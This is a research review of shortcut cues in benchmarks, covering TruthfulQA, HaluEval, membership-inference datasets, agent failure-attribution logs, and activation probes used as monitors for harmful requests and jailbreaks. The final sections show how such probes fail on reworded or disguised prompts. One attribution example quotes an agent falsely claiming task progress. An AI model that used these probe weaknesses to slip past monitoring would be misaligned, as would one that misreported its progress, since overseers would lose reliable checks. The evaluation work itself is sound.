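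These rules are less shallow than a word count, because judging whether one option implies another requires understanding both. Turner therefore used a language model to apply the rules, and the 66.6% is the better guide to what a model of that time could gain from the options alone. The figure still counts against the benchmark, since skill at comparing options has little to do with truthfulness.

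HaluEval, the benchmark of accurate and hallucinated answers, has a much cruder surface cue, the length of the answer. In its question-answering part, calling every answer of more than 27 characters a hallucination is right 93.3% of the time. The best length threshold gets 82.6% on the dialogue part and 67.4% on the summaries. GPT-3.5 scored 62.6%, 72.4% and 58.5% on the same three parts, so it can't have used length much in the question-answering part. Turner and Kurzeja chose each threshold on the same data they used to score it, but a single number fitted to thousands of answers has little room to overfit.

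Other benchmarks can have the same problem. Namjoo and colleagues found that HaluBench, a later test for hallucination detectors, takes 10,000 of its 14,900 examples word for word from HaluEval's question-answering part. On those examples, their six surface features separated accurate answers from hallucinated ones with an AUROC of 0.971. On MedHallu, a medical benchmark with hallucinations written by a language model, the features reached 0.821. Word count alone reached 0.710, so length was only part of the cue.

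### The binary-choice version

In January 2025, TruthfulQA's creators replied to a draft of Turner's analysis. They agreed that the multiple-choice format had a flaw, but argued that past scores were probably still valid. In the original procedure, a model assigned a probability to each answer separately, and the most probable one counted as its choice. Showing a model all the options at once, which lets it look for the odd one out, became common only later. Their own evaluations in 2021 and 2022 also found no sign that models significantly exploited such cues.

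They then built a binary version with one correct and one incorrect answer per question, and used it to test whether models had been using the extra options to narrow down the answer. If so, capable models should do better on the old version. Nearly all did better on the new one, and scores on the two versions were closely correlated.

This is good evidence against heavy use of the cues, but it could easily miss moderate use, because guessing succeeds more often with two options than with five or six. Suppose that a model knows the answer to 60% of the questions. On the binary version it guesses on the rest and scores 80%. On the old version, suppose that it picks the odd one out on half of the questions it doesn't know, succeeding 73% of the time, and guesses on the other half. It would score

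0.6 + 0.2 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.22 = 0.79

This model relies on the cue for a fifth of all questions, yet does slightly worse on the old version. The creators recommended switching to the binary version anyway, since future models might exploit the flaw even if past ones had not.

Each incorrect answer in the new version was chosen by hand to express the misconception and, where possible, resemble the correct answer in format and length. Each question has only two options, so neither can be the odd one out. The published file has 790 pairs, because 27 of the 817 questions lack a suitable incorrect answer.

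### Six surface features

In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo's team tested whether the 790 pairs still differed in style. They described each answer by six features: whether it opens with a negation, its number of negation words, the share of its words that are hedges such as "probably", its word count, its average word length, and the share of its words that are distinct. A logistic regression on these features alone, without the questions, correctly labelled 68.9% of the answers as true or false, with an AUROC of 0.715. The team kept both answers to each question together when splitting the data into training and test sets.

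The benchmark's creators had matched length quite well, with true answers averaging 9.4 words and false ones 8.6. Negation was far less balanced. It opened 25% of the true answers and 6% of the false ones, and the word "nothing" occurred in 61 true answers and no false ones. Dropping the feature for opening negations hardly changed the AUROC, because the feature that counts negation words also includes opening ones. Dropping both features lowered the AUROC from 0.715 to 0.592.

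Whether this is an artifact depends on what TruthfulQA is for. The true answer to a question about a superstition is often "nothing happens," so a benchmark of misconceptions will contain many true negations. Namjoo and colleagues accept this, but object to such a strong cue in a general test of whether models can tell truth from falsehood. In practice, a model that had learned only to deny things would look more truthful than it is.

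In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a higher-capacity classifier, the small language model Qwen3-4B, to choose between the two answers without the question. It reached 83%. This is not directly comparable with 68.9%, because the six-feature classifier judges each answer alone. Qwen3-4B's score may also partly reflect factual knowledge. It may recognize, without seeing the question, that watermelon seeds do pass through the digestive system, whereas a classifier that counts negations has no such knowledge.

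*BenchMarker* reports that large models answered most TruthfulQA questions from the choices alone, but could usually infer the question as well. Excluding the cases where they inferred the question cut the estimated rate of shortcuts from 83% to 6%. The lower estimate is probably too low, since a model that infers the question may still prefer the answer that begins with "no".

### Pruning the pairs that carry the cue

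Namjoo's team then tried to repair the benchmark by deleting pairs. Their algorithm, Audit-Prune, takes a target AUROC, θ, and tries to keep as many pairs as possible while bringing the six-feature classifier down to it:

1. Fit the classifier to the current pairs and measure its cross-validated AUROC.
2. If the AUROC is above θ, score every pair by how strongly it reinforces the cues that the classifier uses.
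3. Delete the pair with the highest score and return to step 1.
4. Once the AUROC is at or below θ, go back through the deleted pairs and restore each one that doesn't push it above θ. Repeat until no more pairs can return.

The score in step 2 is

b = sum of |weight| × |gap|

A pair's score is the sum, over features, of the gap between its true and false answers, in standard deviations, multiplied by the classifier's weight for that feature. The sum includes only features on which the pair differs in the same direction as the dataset as a whole. Suppose that negation count has a weight of 0.8 and word count a weight of 0.1, and that true answers generally have more of both. A pair whose true answer has 1.5 standard deviations more negations but fewer words scores 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, and its length adds nothing. A pair with the extra negations in its *false* answer scores nothing for negation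 and will probably be kept.

Refitting after every deletion turned out to be important. When the team scored all the pairs once and deleted them in that fixed order, the AUROC never fell below 0.583. The full algorithm could go much lower, at a price in pairs:

| Target θ | Pairs kept | AUROC of the six-feature classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 790 | 0.715 | 68.9% |
| 0.60 | 598 | 0.599 | 59.7% |
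| 0.55 | 492 | 0.550 | 54.6% |
| 0.53 | 476 | 0.528 | 52.2% |
| 0.52 | 408 | 0.519 | 51.8% |

Lowering the target from 0.55 to 0.53 removes only 16 more pairs, but lowering it to 0.52 removes another 68. The team released the 476-pair version, which includes 89 pairs restored in step 4. The algorithm deletes one pair at a time without looking ahead, so these figures are not the best possible. A variant with a different score kept 559 pairs at a target of 0.55, but only 386 at 0.53.

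### What pruning leaves behind

The pruned benchmark still contains negations, but they no longer predict the answer, because Audit-Prune deleted pairs that follow the pattern and kept those that go against it. This changes what the benchmark covers. Only 6 of 22 pairs about superstitions survive, 3 of 16 about nutrition and 1 of 10 about politics, while all 9 in the "subjective" category do. Every category keeps at least one pair, and Namjoo and colleagues describe the pruning as broad, but superstitions are close to the centre of what TruthfulQA was meant to test, so removing almost three quarters of them is a significant loss.

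The AUROC of 0.528 also overstates the algorithm's success, because it is the quantity the algorithm was lowering. The same features give only 0.591 on SNLI, even though classifiers that use the hypothesis's words do far better than chance there. A set that passes the six-feature audit could therefore still contain plenty of word cues. The team acknowledges that a low score limits only the leakage that these features can express.

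They also ran a test that the algorithm had not optimized for. A language model wrote 131 new pairs with the cues reversed, so that the false answer was longer, hedged and opened with a negation, while the true answer was a short, plain assertion. They trained nine classifiers on representations from language models, once with all 790 TruthfulQA pairs and once with the pruned 476. On the reversed pairs, five of the nine did significantly better after training on the pruned set. The classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B scored 26.7% after training on the full set, 45.0% after training on the pruned set, and an average of 24.2% after training on random sets of 476 pairs. On 131 ordinary questions, none of the nine classifiers' scores changed significantly.

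So pruning weakened the cue for classifiers that were free to use other features, but may not have removed it, since 45% is still below chance. But the reversed pairs are rather strange. The instructions for writing them give "Never do ostriches resist burying their heads" as a good way to start a false answer. A second language model flagged 40 of the pairs because the restyled falsehood might have changed in meaning, and the team kept them after checking every pair by hand.

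Evidence from other benchmarks is less encouraging. GoldenSwag is a filtered version of HellaSwag, a commonsense test. Models that see only the answer choices, without fine-tuning on them, do worse on GoldenSwag than on the original. But when Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the choices, it reached 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag, so the filtering had left cues that a model could learn through training. One possible reason is that filtering can introduce new regularities. According to *BenchMarker*, the filtering reduced differences in length between the choices but raised the share of items with grammatical inconsistencies from 68% to 79%.

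In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) tested whether removing the questions that one model can answer from the options alone stops another model from doing the same. On 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's examination for judges, where guessing would get 25%, the best surface rule was to choose the option with the most words, which got 30.1%. Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options, in eight random orders, and deleted every question it got right at least five times. On the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku scored 20.4%, which is below chance, but GPT-5.6 still got 51.5% right without seeing the question.

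Nearly all the other models also did well on the deleted questions, so the filter had detected a real effect. But GPT-5.6 could still answer many questions from the options alone that Haiku could not. Ovcharov attributes this to the plausibility of the options. In one question, the correct option says that children under 14 may carry out "minor" everyday transactions, and a wrong option replaces "minor" with "various", which is not how the law puts it. A model that knows the civil code can spot this without reading the question, but it is still using legal knowledge, which is a large part of what the examination is meant to test. Rewriting the wrong options didn't produce a neutral test either. It lowered accuracy without the question to 16.8%, which is so far below chance that the options must still contain a usable cue.

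The same limit applies to safety benchmarks. WMDP-Bio is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons, and developers want a safe model to do badly on it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering such knowledge out of training data, found that three models all got the same 405 of its 1,273 questions right when shown only the answer choices. The study removed these questions, leaving a "robust" set of 868. This was sensible, because a model with no dangerous knowledge could otherwise appear to have some. Going by Ovcharov's results, though, the remaining questions are robust only against models about as capable as those three.

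### Whether model rankings change

Many people use benchmarks mainly to compare models, and for that purpose a cue matters only if it helps some models more than others. Namjoo's team ranked 14 open models on the full TruthfulQA and on the pruned version. The rank correlation was 0.915, where 1 would mean an identical order. Random subsets of the same size averaged 0.961, and 8% of them fell below 0.915, so the pruning changed the order little more than deleting pairs at random would. *BenchMarker* took 12 benchmarks and removed the questions it had flagged for shortcuts, and the ranking of ten models did not change. Removing badly written questions moved some models by up to two places.

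Stable rankings are reassuring for someone choosing between models, but they don't show that the scores are accurate. Rankings could be stable because none of the models used the cue, or because all of them gained about equally from it. The 14 models Namjoo tested were also fairly small, from DistilGPT-2 to Qwen2.5-14B. Ovcharov's results suggest that rankings could be less stable when a few models are much more capable than the rest, since those models would gain most from the options.

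Chandak's team did find changes in rankings when they removed the answer options. They had models answer questions from two harder benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, in their own words, and used another language model to check each answer against the correct one. Several models moved up or down significantly, and scores on GPQA Diamond fell by more than 20 points. Surface cues in the options may explain part of this, but the change in rankings can't be attributed to cues alone, because producing an answer is harder than recognizing one even when the options contain no cues.

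## Membership inference and agent-failure benchmarks

The way researchers collect a benchmark's examples can also reveal its labels. This happened in membership inference, the task of deciding whether a text was in a model's training data. People use it to look for copyrighted books or leaked test questions in training data, and to check whether a developer has removed something from a model. Most of the methods, which researchers call attacks, rely on how well the model predicts the text. The simplest uses the model's average loss, which tends to be lower on texts from its training data. Min-K%, a popular refinement, uses only the words to which the model gave the lowest probabilities.

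A fair test needs members and non-members that differ only in membership. For a small model, researchers can split one collection of texts at random, train on one part and hold back the other. Training a large language model to test an attack costs too much, and many developers don't disclose their training data. Since 2023, many researchers have therefore assembled the two groups after the model was trained. In WikiMIA, a widely used dataset, the members are Wikipedia event pages from before 2017, and the non-members are event pages from 2023 onward. Only the first group could be in the training data of a model trained between those dates. But this perfectly confounds membership with date, so any feature that distinguishes old text from new also predicts the label.

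Attacks that query the model can also detect the date. A model trained in 2020 will probably predict a page about a 2023 election less accurately than one about a 2014 election, even if neither page was in its training data.

### Attacks that never query the model

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried to predict membership in eight published datasets without using any model. They had three "blind" attacks:

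- Date detection extracts every date in a text and calls the text a member if they all fall before some threshold.
- A bag-of-words classifier trains on 80% of the members and non-members and predicts the rest.
- The rare n-gram attack takes every sequence of one to five words and divides the share of members that contain it by the share of non-members that do. It repeatedly picks the sequence with the highest ratio, then calls a new text a member if it contains any of the chosen sequences.

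The n-gram attack is meant for cases where false alarms must be rare. Many papers on membership inference report the share of members an attack finds when it wrongly flags only 1% or 5% of non-members.

| Dataset | Measure | Best published attack | Blind attack | Type of blind attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | members found at 5% false alarms | 43.2% | 94.7% | bag-of-words |
| BookMIA | AUROC | 0.880 | 0.914 | bag-of-words |
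| Temporal Wiki | AUROC | 0.796 | 0.799 | n-grams |
| Temporal arXiv | AUROC | 0.745 | 0.753 | bag-of-words |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | members found at 1% false alarms | 5.9% | 10.6% | dates |
| arXiv, one month against the next | members found at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 2.7% | n-grams |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | members found at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 8.9% | n-grams |
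| Project Gutenberg books | members found at 1% false alarms | 18.8% | 55.1% | n-grams |

The comparison is somewhat uneven because two of the blind attacks learn from labelled members and non-members, which Min-K% does not need. Three of the eight leads are also smaller than one percentage point. On BookMIA, the blind classifier benefited from having the same authors in its training and test data. When Das and colleagues kept the authors separate, its AUROC fell to 0.803, below the published 0.880. A blind attack can still cast doubt on a result without beating it, because if the text alone gives 0.80, most of an attack's 0.88 may have nothing to do with the model.

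Some of these datasets came from researchers who had tried to prevent the problem. The Gutenberg books all date from 1850 to 1910, and members and non-members were separated only by when Project Gutenberg put them online. But between those times, the site had changed the links in its prefaces from ".htm" to ".html". Even without any formatting, the blind attack found 16.6% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members. For LAION-MI, researchers had selected captions so that the two groups were hard to distinguish on average. But the non-member captions were machine translations into English, so stray Cyrillic letters and non-breaking spaces occurred almost only among members. Each such character appears in fewer than 1% of member captions, which hardly affects an average but is very useful to an attacker who needs only a few confident guesses.

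### Random splits and other remedies

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) independently reached the same conclusion in *SoK*, a preprint released the same week. They trained a classifier on word counts from six datasets whose creators had collected members and non-members after the target models had been trained. Its AUROC was about 0.99 on WikiMIA and 0.94 on BookMIA, but only 0.69 on arXiv papers and about 0.60 on arXiv abstracts and Stack Exchange posts. Years were the most predictive words in WikiMIA. In BookMIA, they were fragments such as "didn" and "wasn", because the formatting of contractions had changed.

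Running the attacks on a random split gives better evidence of whether they use these cues. Meeus and colleagues tested 11 attacks on Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose training data came with a random held-out sample. On six kinds of text, none scored above 0.54. Min-K% had earlier reached 0.74 on WikiMIA and 0.88 on BookMIA, although with different models.

Repetition in internet text may also explain the low scores. In the Wikipedia part of this split, members and non-members share on average 32.5% of their seven-word sequences, so the model has effectively seen parts of many non-members. To avoid this, Meeus and colleagues also used made-up sequences that an earlier project had inserted into the training data of another model, CroissantLLM. The best attack scored 0.70 on sequences repeated 1,000 times, compared with 0.54 for word counts, but only 0.58 on sequences repeated ten times. So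 the attacks can detect membership, but they seem to require much heavier memorization than most ordinary text receives.

Random splits and inserted sequences are two of the remedies that Meeus and colleagues recommend. A third is to fine-tune a model on a random half of a small dataset, though the results may not carry over to pretraining. For models that offer none of these options, they suggest comparing texts from just before and just after the end of data collection. With arXiv papers from February and March 2023, this lowered the word-count AUROC from 0.69 to 0.53. Small cues remain even then. Das and colleagues found that papers from March were about 25 times as likely to mention GPT-4, which came out that month. (Data on whether models recognize that they are being tested has the same collection problem when test and ordinary conversations come from different sources.)

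Filtering a random split can reintroduce a difference between members and non-members. MIMIR is a version of the Pythia split without the non-members that overlap heavily with the training data. On code from GitHub, removing non-members with more than 80% overlap in 13-word sequences raised the AUROC of the word-count baseline from 0.51 to 0.68. A stricter threshold of 20% overlap in seven-word sequences raised it to 0.86. So much code is duplicated that the non-members left after filtering are mostly unusual files, which are easy to recognize.

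### What a score of 0.646 means

*Leak It* (Maricato, August 2026) extended the comparison to attacks that only sample text from a model. These attacks give the model the beginning of a document, sample several continuations, and measure how well they match the real continuation or each other. On WikiMIA, a blind TF-IDF classifier had an AUROC of 0.970, while matching samples to the real continuation scored 0.52. On MIMIR, with the milder filter, date detection fell to 0.556, but the TF-IDF classifier still scored 0.646. Adding the continuation match to that classifier raised its AUROC by 0.009, with a 95% interval from −0.009 to 0.024.

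Maricato takes the low score for date detection to confirm that the split is clean. I think this is too generous, because dates are only one kind of cue. If members and non-members came from the same distribution, no classifier should score above 0.5 except by chance, and with about a thousand documents, chance would rarely add more than 0.04.

The filtering of GitHub files may explain part of this result, but probably not all of it. If half of the documents were GitHub files with an AUROC of 0.68, the rest were at chance, and scores were normally distributed, the best possible AUROC for the whole set would be about 0.61. Either Maricato's classifier found more signal in the GitHub files than Meeus and colleagues did, or the other text also contains cues. Either way, the score to beat on this data is 0.646, not 0.5. An attack based on how well a document compresses scored 0.614 with the smallest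 Pythia model tested, which is modestly above chance but below this baseline.

Models may still leak their training data despite these results. Maricato also took 500 training documents that contained an email address or telephone number, gave Pythia-6.9B the text just before it, and sampled 32 continuations. For 83 documents (16.6%), the model produced the exact address or number, but not after an unrelated text. A blind classifier can't do this. The control excludes strings that the model produces regardless of context, but not addresses that it could guess from a name and a company in the preceding text. Telephone numbers are harder to guess, and the rate for those was still 9.5%.

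### Always naming the last step

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, often by calling tools. Failure attribution means using the log of a failed run to identify the step that caused the failure or, in a team of agents, the agent responsible. Researchers often use a second language model, called a judge, to do this.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, compared such methods with three positional baselines, which always output the first, middle or last step regardless of the run's content. For each of 14 splits of five benchmarks, they chose the rule that scored best on a random half of the runs and tested it on the other half. The table gives the results. Its SWE-bench rule was instead chosen and scored on the same runs.

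| Benchmark | Runs | Best positional rule | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench retail, Llama 8B | 110 | 96% | 31% |
| τ-bench airline, Llama 8B | 34 | 88% | 50% |
| τ-bench airline, Llama 70B | 39 | 67% | 14% |
| τ-bench airline, Gemma 27B | 27 | 40% | 11% |
| τ-bench airline, Qwen 7B | 47 | 11% | 11% |
| Who&When (teams of agents), two splits | 184 | 11–14% | 4–12% |
| TRAIL (long agent logs), two splits | 143 | 0–13% | 3–6% |
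| ProcessBench (mathematical solutions), four splits | 2,221 | 16–23% | 14–21% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 120 | 5% | about 1.5% |

In the first three rows, always naming the last step beat every other method tested. A method based on the agent's activations scored 12%, 53% and 31%.

The reason is how Naagarajan and Streif labelled the runs. In τ-bench, an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop, and success depends on the final state of a database. They replayed each failed run and checked after every step whether the correct actions could still produce the right database. If the agent made a change that ruled this out, they labelled that change the decisive step. But only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had such a step. In the others, the agent had stopped with the task unfinished, and by convention they put the label at the point where it gave up, which is usually the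 end of the run.

When Naagarajan and Streif scored the positional rules only on failures with a verified step, the best rule got 44%, about the same as random guessing at 43%. This result rests on only 38 runs, most of them evidently short. The 11.1% share also does not hold for agents in general. It was 36.4% for airline tasks, 2.3% for shop tasks, and 87.4% for telecom tasks in a later version of the benchmark. Because Naagarajan and Streif chose the labelling convention themselves, the first rows of the table show how much damage such a convention can do, but not how common the problem is.

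The convention also makes judges look worse than they are. One judge named the labelled step in 41% of the Llama 8B airline failures. Once the prompt explained that giving up counted as the decisive step, its accuracy rose to 85%, slightly below the 88% achieved by always naming the last step.

On benchmarks with labels from other sources, some methods clearly do more than guess positions. Of ten published results on Who&When, six beat the best positional rule by more than sampling error. The best system scored 51.6% on the algorithm-generated split, where always naming the first step scores 15.9%. The comparison used only three positional rules, though, and always naming the *second* step scores 26.0% on that split, slightly more than the best result in the paper that introduced the benchmark (25.4%).

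### A step that gives itself away

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, October 2026) looked for cues to the faulty step in the text of the steps. It used Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When with deliberately injected errors. The benchmark's creators add an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step to make it err there, then let the run continue. Xu and Gao trained a TF-IDF classifier that scores each step separately and picks the one with the highest score. On 311 runs of ALFAgent, which does household tasks in a text game, the classifier found the faulty step every time, while GPT-4.1, reading the whole run, found it in 58.8%. On 3,276 runs of a second agent, the classifier found the faulty step in 95.2% using only the agent's written reasoning.

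In one ALFAgent run, the agent finds a drawer empty and then writes that the book it is looking for "has been accounted for". A reader needs the earlier step to know that this is false, but the classifier picked the right step without it. The words with the largest weights include "already", "so" and "now". These words may be traces of the injected instruction or typical of an agent that wrongly claims progress, and Xu and Gao's tests can't distinguish between the two explanations.

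### Gains and losses

A judge and a baseline can have the same accuracy for very different reasons. Xu and Gao therefore split the difference between them into two parts. Gains, G, are the share of runs that the judge gets right and the baseline gets wrong. Losses, L, are the share for which the reverse is true. Runs that both get right count equally towards both accuracies and cancel out, so

accuracy(judge) − accuracy(baseline) = G − L

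The numbers in the table come from runs with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The baseline for AFTraj, a benchmark with both injected and natural errors, is a TF-IDF classifier that reads one step at a time. For DVD and EVA, two agents that answer questions about videos, the baseline is to always name the last step.

| Data | Both right | Gains | Losses | Both wrong | Judge minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
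| AFTraj | 36 | 46 | 46 | 35 | 0 |
| EVA | 399 | 2 | 1 | 346 | +1 |
| DVD | 84 | 27 | 39 | 18 | −12 |

The judge is about as accurate as the baseline on both AFTraj and EVA. On EVA, this is because GPT-4.1 named the last step in 744 of 748 runs, so its answers almost always matched the baseline's. On AFTraj, the judge and the word classifier each found 46 errors that the other missed.

Gains on a subset of errors need their own baseline. Although GPT-4.1 loses overall on DVD, it found 27 of the 45 errors that were not at the last step. Always naming the second-to-last step would have done nearly as well, finding 24 of the 45.

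The tie on AFTraj also depends on the mix of errors. On the 108 injected errors, the word classifier got 65.7% and GPT-4.1 got 48.1%. On the 55 natural errors, the classifier got 20.0% and GPT-4.1 got 54.5%. On this evidence, GPT-4.1 is the better choice for a developer who wants to debug real failures. The type of task may explain part of the difference, since all the coding errors were injected and most of the natural errors came from other kinds of task.

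The choice of measure can also make a simple baseline nearly tie with a model. Aegis tests whether a model can identify which agents in a team were at fault. Blaming every agent scores 49.2% on micro-F1, which gives partial credit, and GPT-4.1 scores 50.0%. When only the exact set of agents counts as correct, blaming every agent scores 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scores 20.7%.

### Moving the cue but not the error

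ALFAgent's logs have a second cue besides wording. In 310 of the 311 runs, the agent's written reasoning stops right after the faulty step because of how the benchmark's creators resumed the run. To find out whether judges use this cue, Xu and Gao had a language model write plausible reasoning for all the later steps, leaving the error where it was.

If a judge relied on where the reasoning stops, adding text at the end should lower its accuracy. GPT-4.1 lost 4.2 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9.0. The TF-IDF classifier also lost 9.0, though it reads each step separately and so has no information about where the reasoning stops. The added text may therefore simply be distracting. The two judges had originally got 361 answers right, and they changed none of these to the new last step.

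Xu and Gao then fine-tuned two small models, with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, on the benchmark's labels. Both models found at least 99.7% of the errors in held-out runs, about 41 points more than GPT-4.1. With the added reasoning, the smaller model's score fell by 98 to 99 points and the larger model's by 31 to 36. The same edit had lowered the larger model's score by 4.5 points before fine-tuning, so the model learned to depend on the cue when it was trained on the labels.

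At most 8.4% of the fine-tuned models' answers moved to the new last step. A test that only checked whether answers follow the cue would have missed the dependence, so Xu and Gao also measured accuracy. As a further control, they added one generic sentence to each step either before or after the error. Adding sentences before the error left the stopping point unchanged and did not lower the fine-tuned models' accuracy. Adding them after the error lowered accuracy by between 1.3 and 59.2 points, depending on the model and the random seed. The evidence for dependence is therefore strong, but the measured size of the dependence varies greatly with the edit.

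## Text classifiers compared with activation probes

A language model computes activations whenever it answers a request, so a probe can check the request with almost no extra computation. That makes probes attractive as monitors. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, and Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, studied probes that detect harmful requests. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) used probes to tell ten emotions apart. All four also trained a text classifier on the same labels, as did *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, *Structured but Silent*, and Baez and colleagues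 in their work on sycophancy.

In the table, decimals are AUROCs and percentages are accuracies. Where a study tried several text classifiers, the table gives the best one.

| Study | Property | Test texts | Text classifier | Probe | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | harmful requests | same datasets as training | 84–100% | over 98% | mostly under 5 points |
| Baez and colleagues | giving in on facts, Gemma | same dataset | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
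| | giving in on opinions, Gemma | same dataset | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| | giving in on facts, Llama | same dataset | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| | giving in on opinions, Llama | same dataset | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* | jailbreaks | same dataset | 0.98 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| | content needing moderation | same dataset | 0.87 | 0.84 | −0.04 |
| | toxicity | same dataset | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
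| | sentiment | same dataset | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| *From Encoding to Generation* | ten emotions | same dataset | 54.6% | 63.6% | 9.0 points |
| *Structured but Silent* | three required capabilities, all correct | partly new sources | 86.0% | 94.0% | 8.0 points |
| | the same | misleading wording | 38.6% | 60.5% | 21.8 points |
| | only the capability that the wording disguises | misleading wording | 62.3% | 79.1% | 16.8 points |
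| Tsatsos | harmful requests (XSTest) | new prompt types, alarming words in both classes | 0.73 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.15–0.20 |
| | harmful requests (OR-Bench) | new dataset | 0.64 | 0.67–0.84 | 0.03–0.20 |
| McKenzie and colleagues | high stakes | six new datasets | far lower | 0.92 | large |

McKenzie and colleagues plot their text classifier's scores without giving the numbers, but they describe the gap as large. *Deep Minds* trained its probes on one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, and applied them to a smaller one without using any labels for it, which put the probes at a disadvantage. On the original model, the jailbreak probe scored 0.974, close to the text classifier's 0.981, and the moderation probe scored 0.890, slightly above the text classifier's score on that task.

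### Prompts from the same collections

Wang and colleagues used seven published collections of harmful prompts and four of harmless ones. They paired a harmful collection with a harmless one, trained a probe and a text classifier on 80% of the prompts, and tested both on the rest. The probe used the activations of the model's last layer at the end of the prompt. The text classifier was naive Bayes, which estimates how often each word or short word sequence occurs in each class and multiplies the resulting probabilities.

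Each class came from its own collection, so any difference between the two collections, such as style or subject matter, also predicts the label, as the date did in WikiMIA. Probes on the first layer, where the model has barely begun to combine words, were already 94% to 98% accurate.

A near-tie on such data is weak evidence about the probe. If a word-count classifier gets 97% right, even a probe that detects harm perfectly can beat it by only three points. Wang and colleagues reasonably take the tie as a hint that probes rely on surface patterns, but most of their evidence comes from changing the test prompts.

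The jailbreak data in *Deep Minds* is an even more extreme case. (A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training.) When *Deep Minds* removed every test text containing any of the text classifier's 50 most predictive words, no jailbreaks were left, so this test set can't be used to find out whether a detector works without those words.

### What the harm probes had learned

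Wang and colleagues trained probes on Alpaca, a collection of harmless instructions, and one of two collections of harmful prompts, then tested them on three collections not used in training. Accuracy fell to between 0% and 43% on the new harmful prompts, but stayed between 79% and 95% on new harmless instructions from Dolly. The probes therefore classified most new prompts as harmless, whether or not they were.

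A badly placed threshold could produce this pattern even if harmful prompts still scored higher on average. Tsatsos found that a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one dataset caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another. But the threshold can't fully explain Wang's results. For six of the seven models, the probes trained on a collection called ForbiddenQuestions flagged Dolly's harmless instructions more often than HarmBench's harmful prompts. With Gemma-3-27B, the probe flagged 10.2% of the Dolly instructions and none of the HarmBench prompts. One likely reason is that ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and HarmBench consist mostly of instructions, so a probe could succeed in training by distinguishing questions from instructions.

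Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the prompts while keeping their grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these cleaned prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o also reworded the cleaned prompts, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned "instructional patterns", meaning the phrasing typical of the harmful collections.

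The result for the cleaned prompts supports this well. The recovery after rewording is harder to interpret, because the experiment included no harmful prompts reworded in the same way. Probes that classify most unfamiliar text as harmless would get reworded harmless prompts right without detecting anything about their content.

The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", which contain alarming words but ask for nothing dangerous. The harmless prompts used in training came from general collections, so they included few examples of such words in innocent requests.

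This shows that the probes failed, but the activations may still distinguish harm from alarming vocabulary. Wang and colleagues argue that the models understand harmfulness, because three of them classified 96.5% to 100% of prompts correctly when asked directly. But those prompts came from the same collections that word counts can separate. Tsatsos provides better evidence by training probes on XSTest, using some of the same models. For the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.948 and 0.951 on types of prompt held out from training. The details of the probes differ, but the most obvious reason for the better result is that alarming words occur in both classes of the training data, so a probe can't succeed by detecting them.

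### Prompts whose wording misleads

XSTest suits this comparison because its 200 unsafe prompts reuse the vocabulary of its 250 safe ones. The Python question, for instance, has a counterpart about killing a person. Tsatsos divided the prompts into eight groups, each containing safe prompts and their unsafe counterparts, and tested on each group after training on the other seven. Learning "kill" as a sign of danger would not help a classifier on the test group.

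A classifier using only prompt length scored 0.508, about the same as guessing, and one using single words scored 0.679. The best text classifier used sequences of three to five characters and scored 0.728, perhaps because fragments of words recur even when the whole words are new. The probes on the four base models (models without chat training) beat that classifier in all eight groups.

The probes in *Structured but Silent* predict, before the model answers a user's request, whether the request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or comparison, and whether it would change something in the world, such as a booking. The paper tests them with misleading queries, 220 requests written by GPT-5 whose wording suggests the wrong answer to one of these questions. In one, a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and the user asks how many it lists. The title suggests that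 the model needs to look up live inventory, but the request already contains the answer.

On the property that each request was meant to disguise, the Llama probe got 174 of the 220 right. The best text classifiers got 137. The lead was uneven:

- For outside information, the probe got 56 of 77 right and the best text classifier 50. A difference of six requests could easily be chance.
- For calculation or comparison, the probe got 47 of 70 right and the best text classifier 39. Both classifiers based on word counts got 31, which is worse than guessing.
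- For changes in the world, the probe got 71 of 73 right and the best text classifier 58.

The probe did best on the property with the most superficial definition. The paper labels a request as changing the world only if it contains an explicit verb for doing so, so "book a hotel" counts and "find a hotel" does not, even if the user obviously means to book one later. A classifier applying this rule mainly has to recognize which words are commands. A program that parses the sentence could probably do that, though a word count can't. The probe's margin on this property is good evidence that the activations contain grammatical information beyond word counts, but it doesn't show that they represent what a task requires in the abstract.

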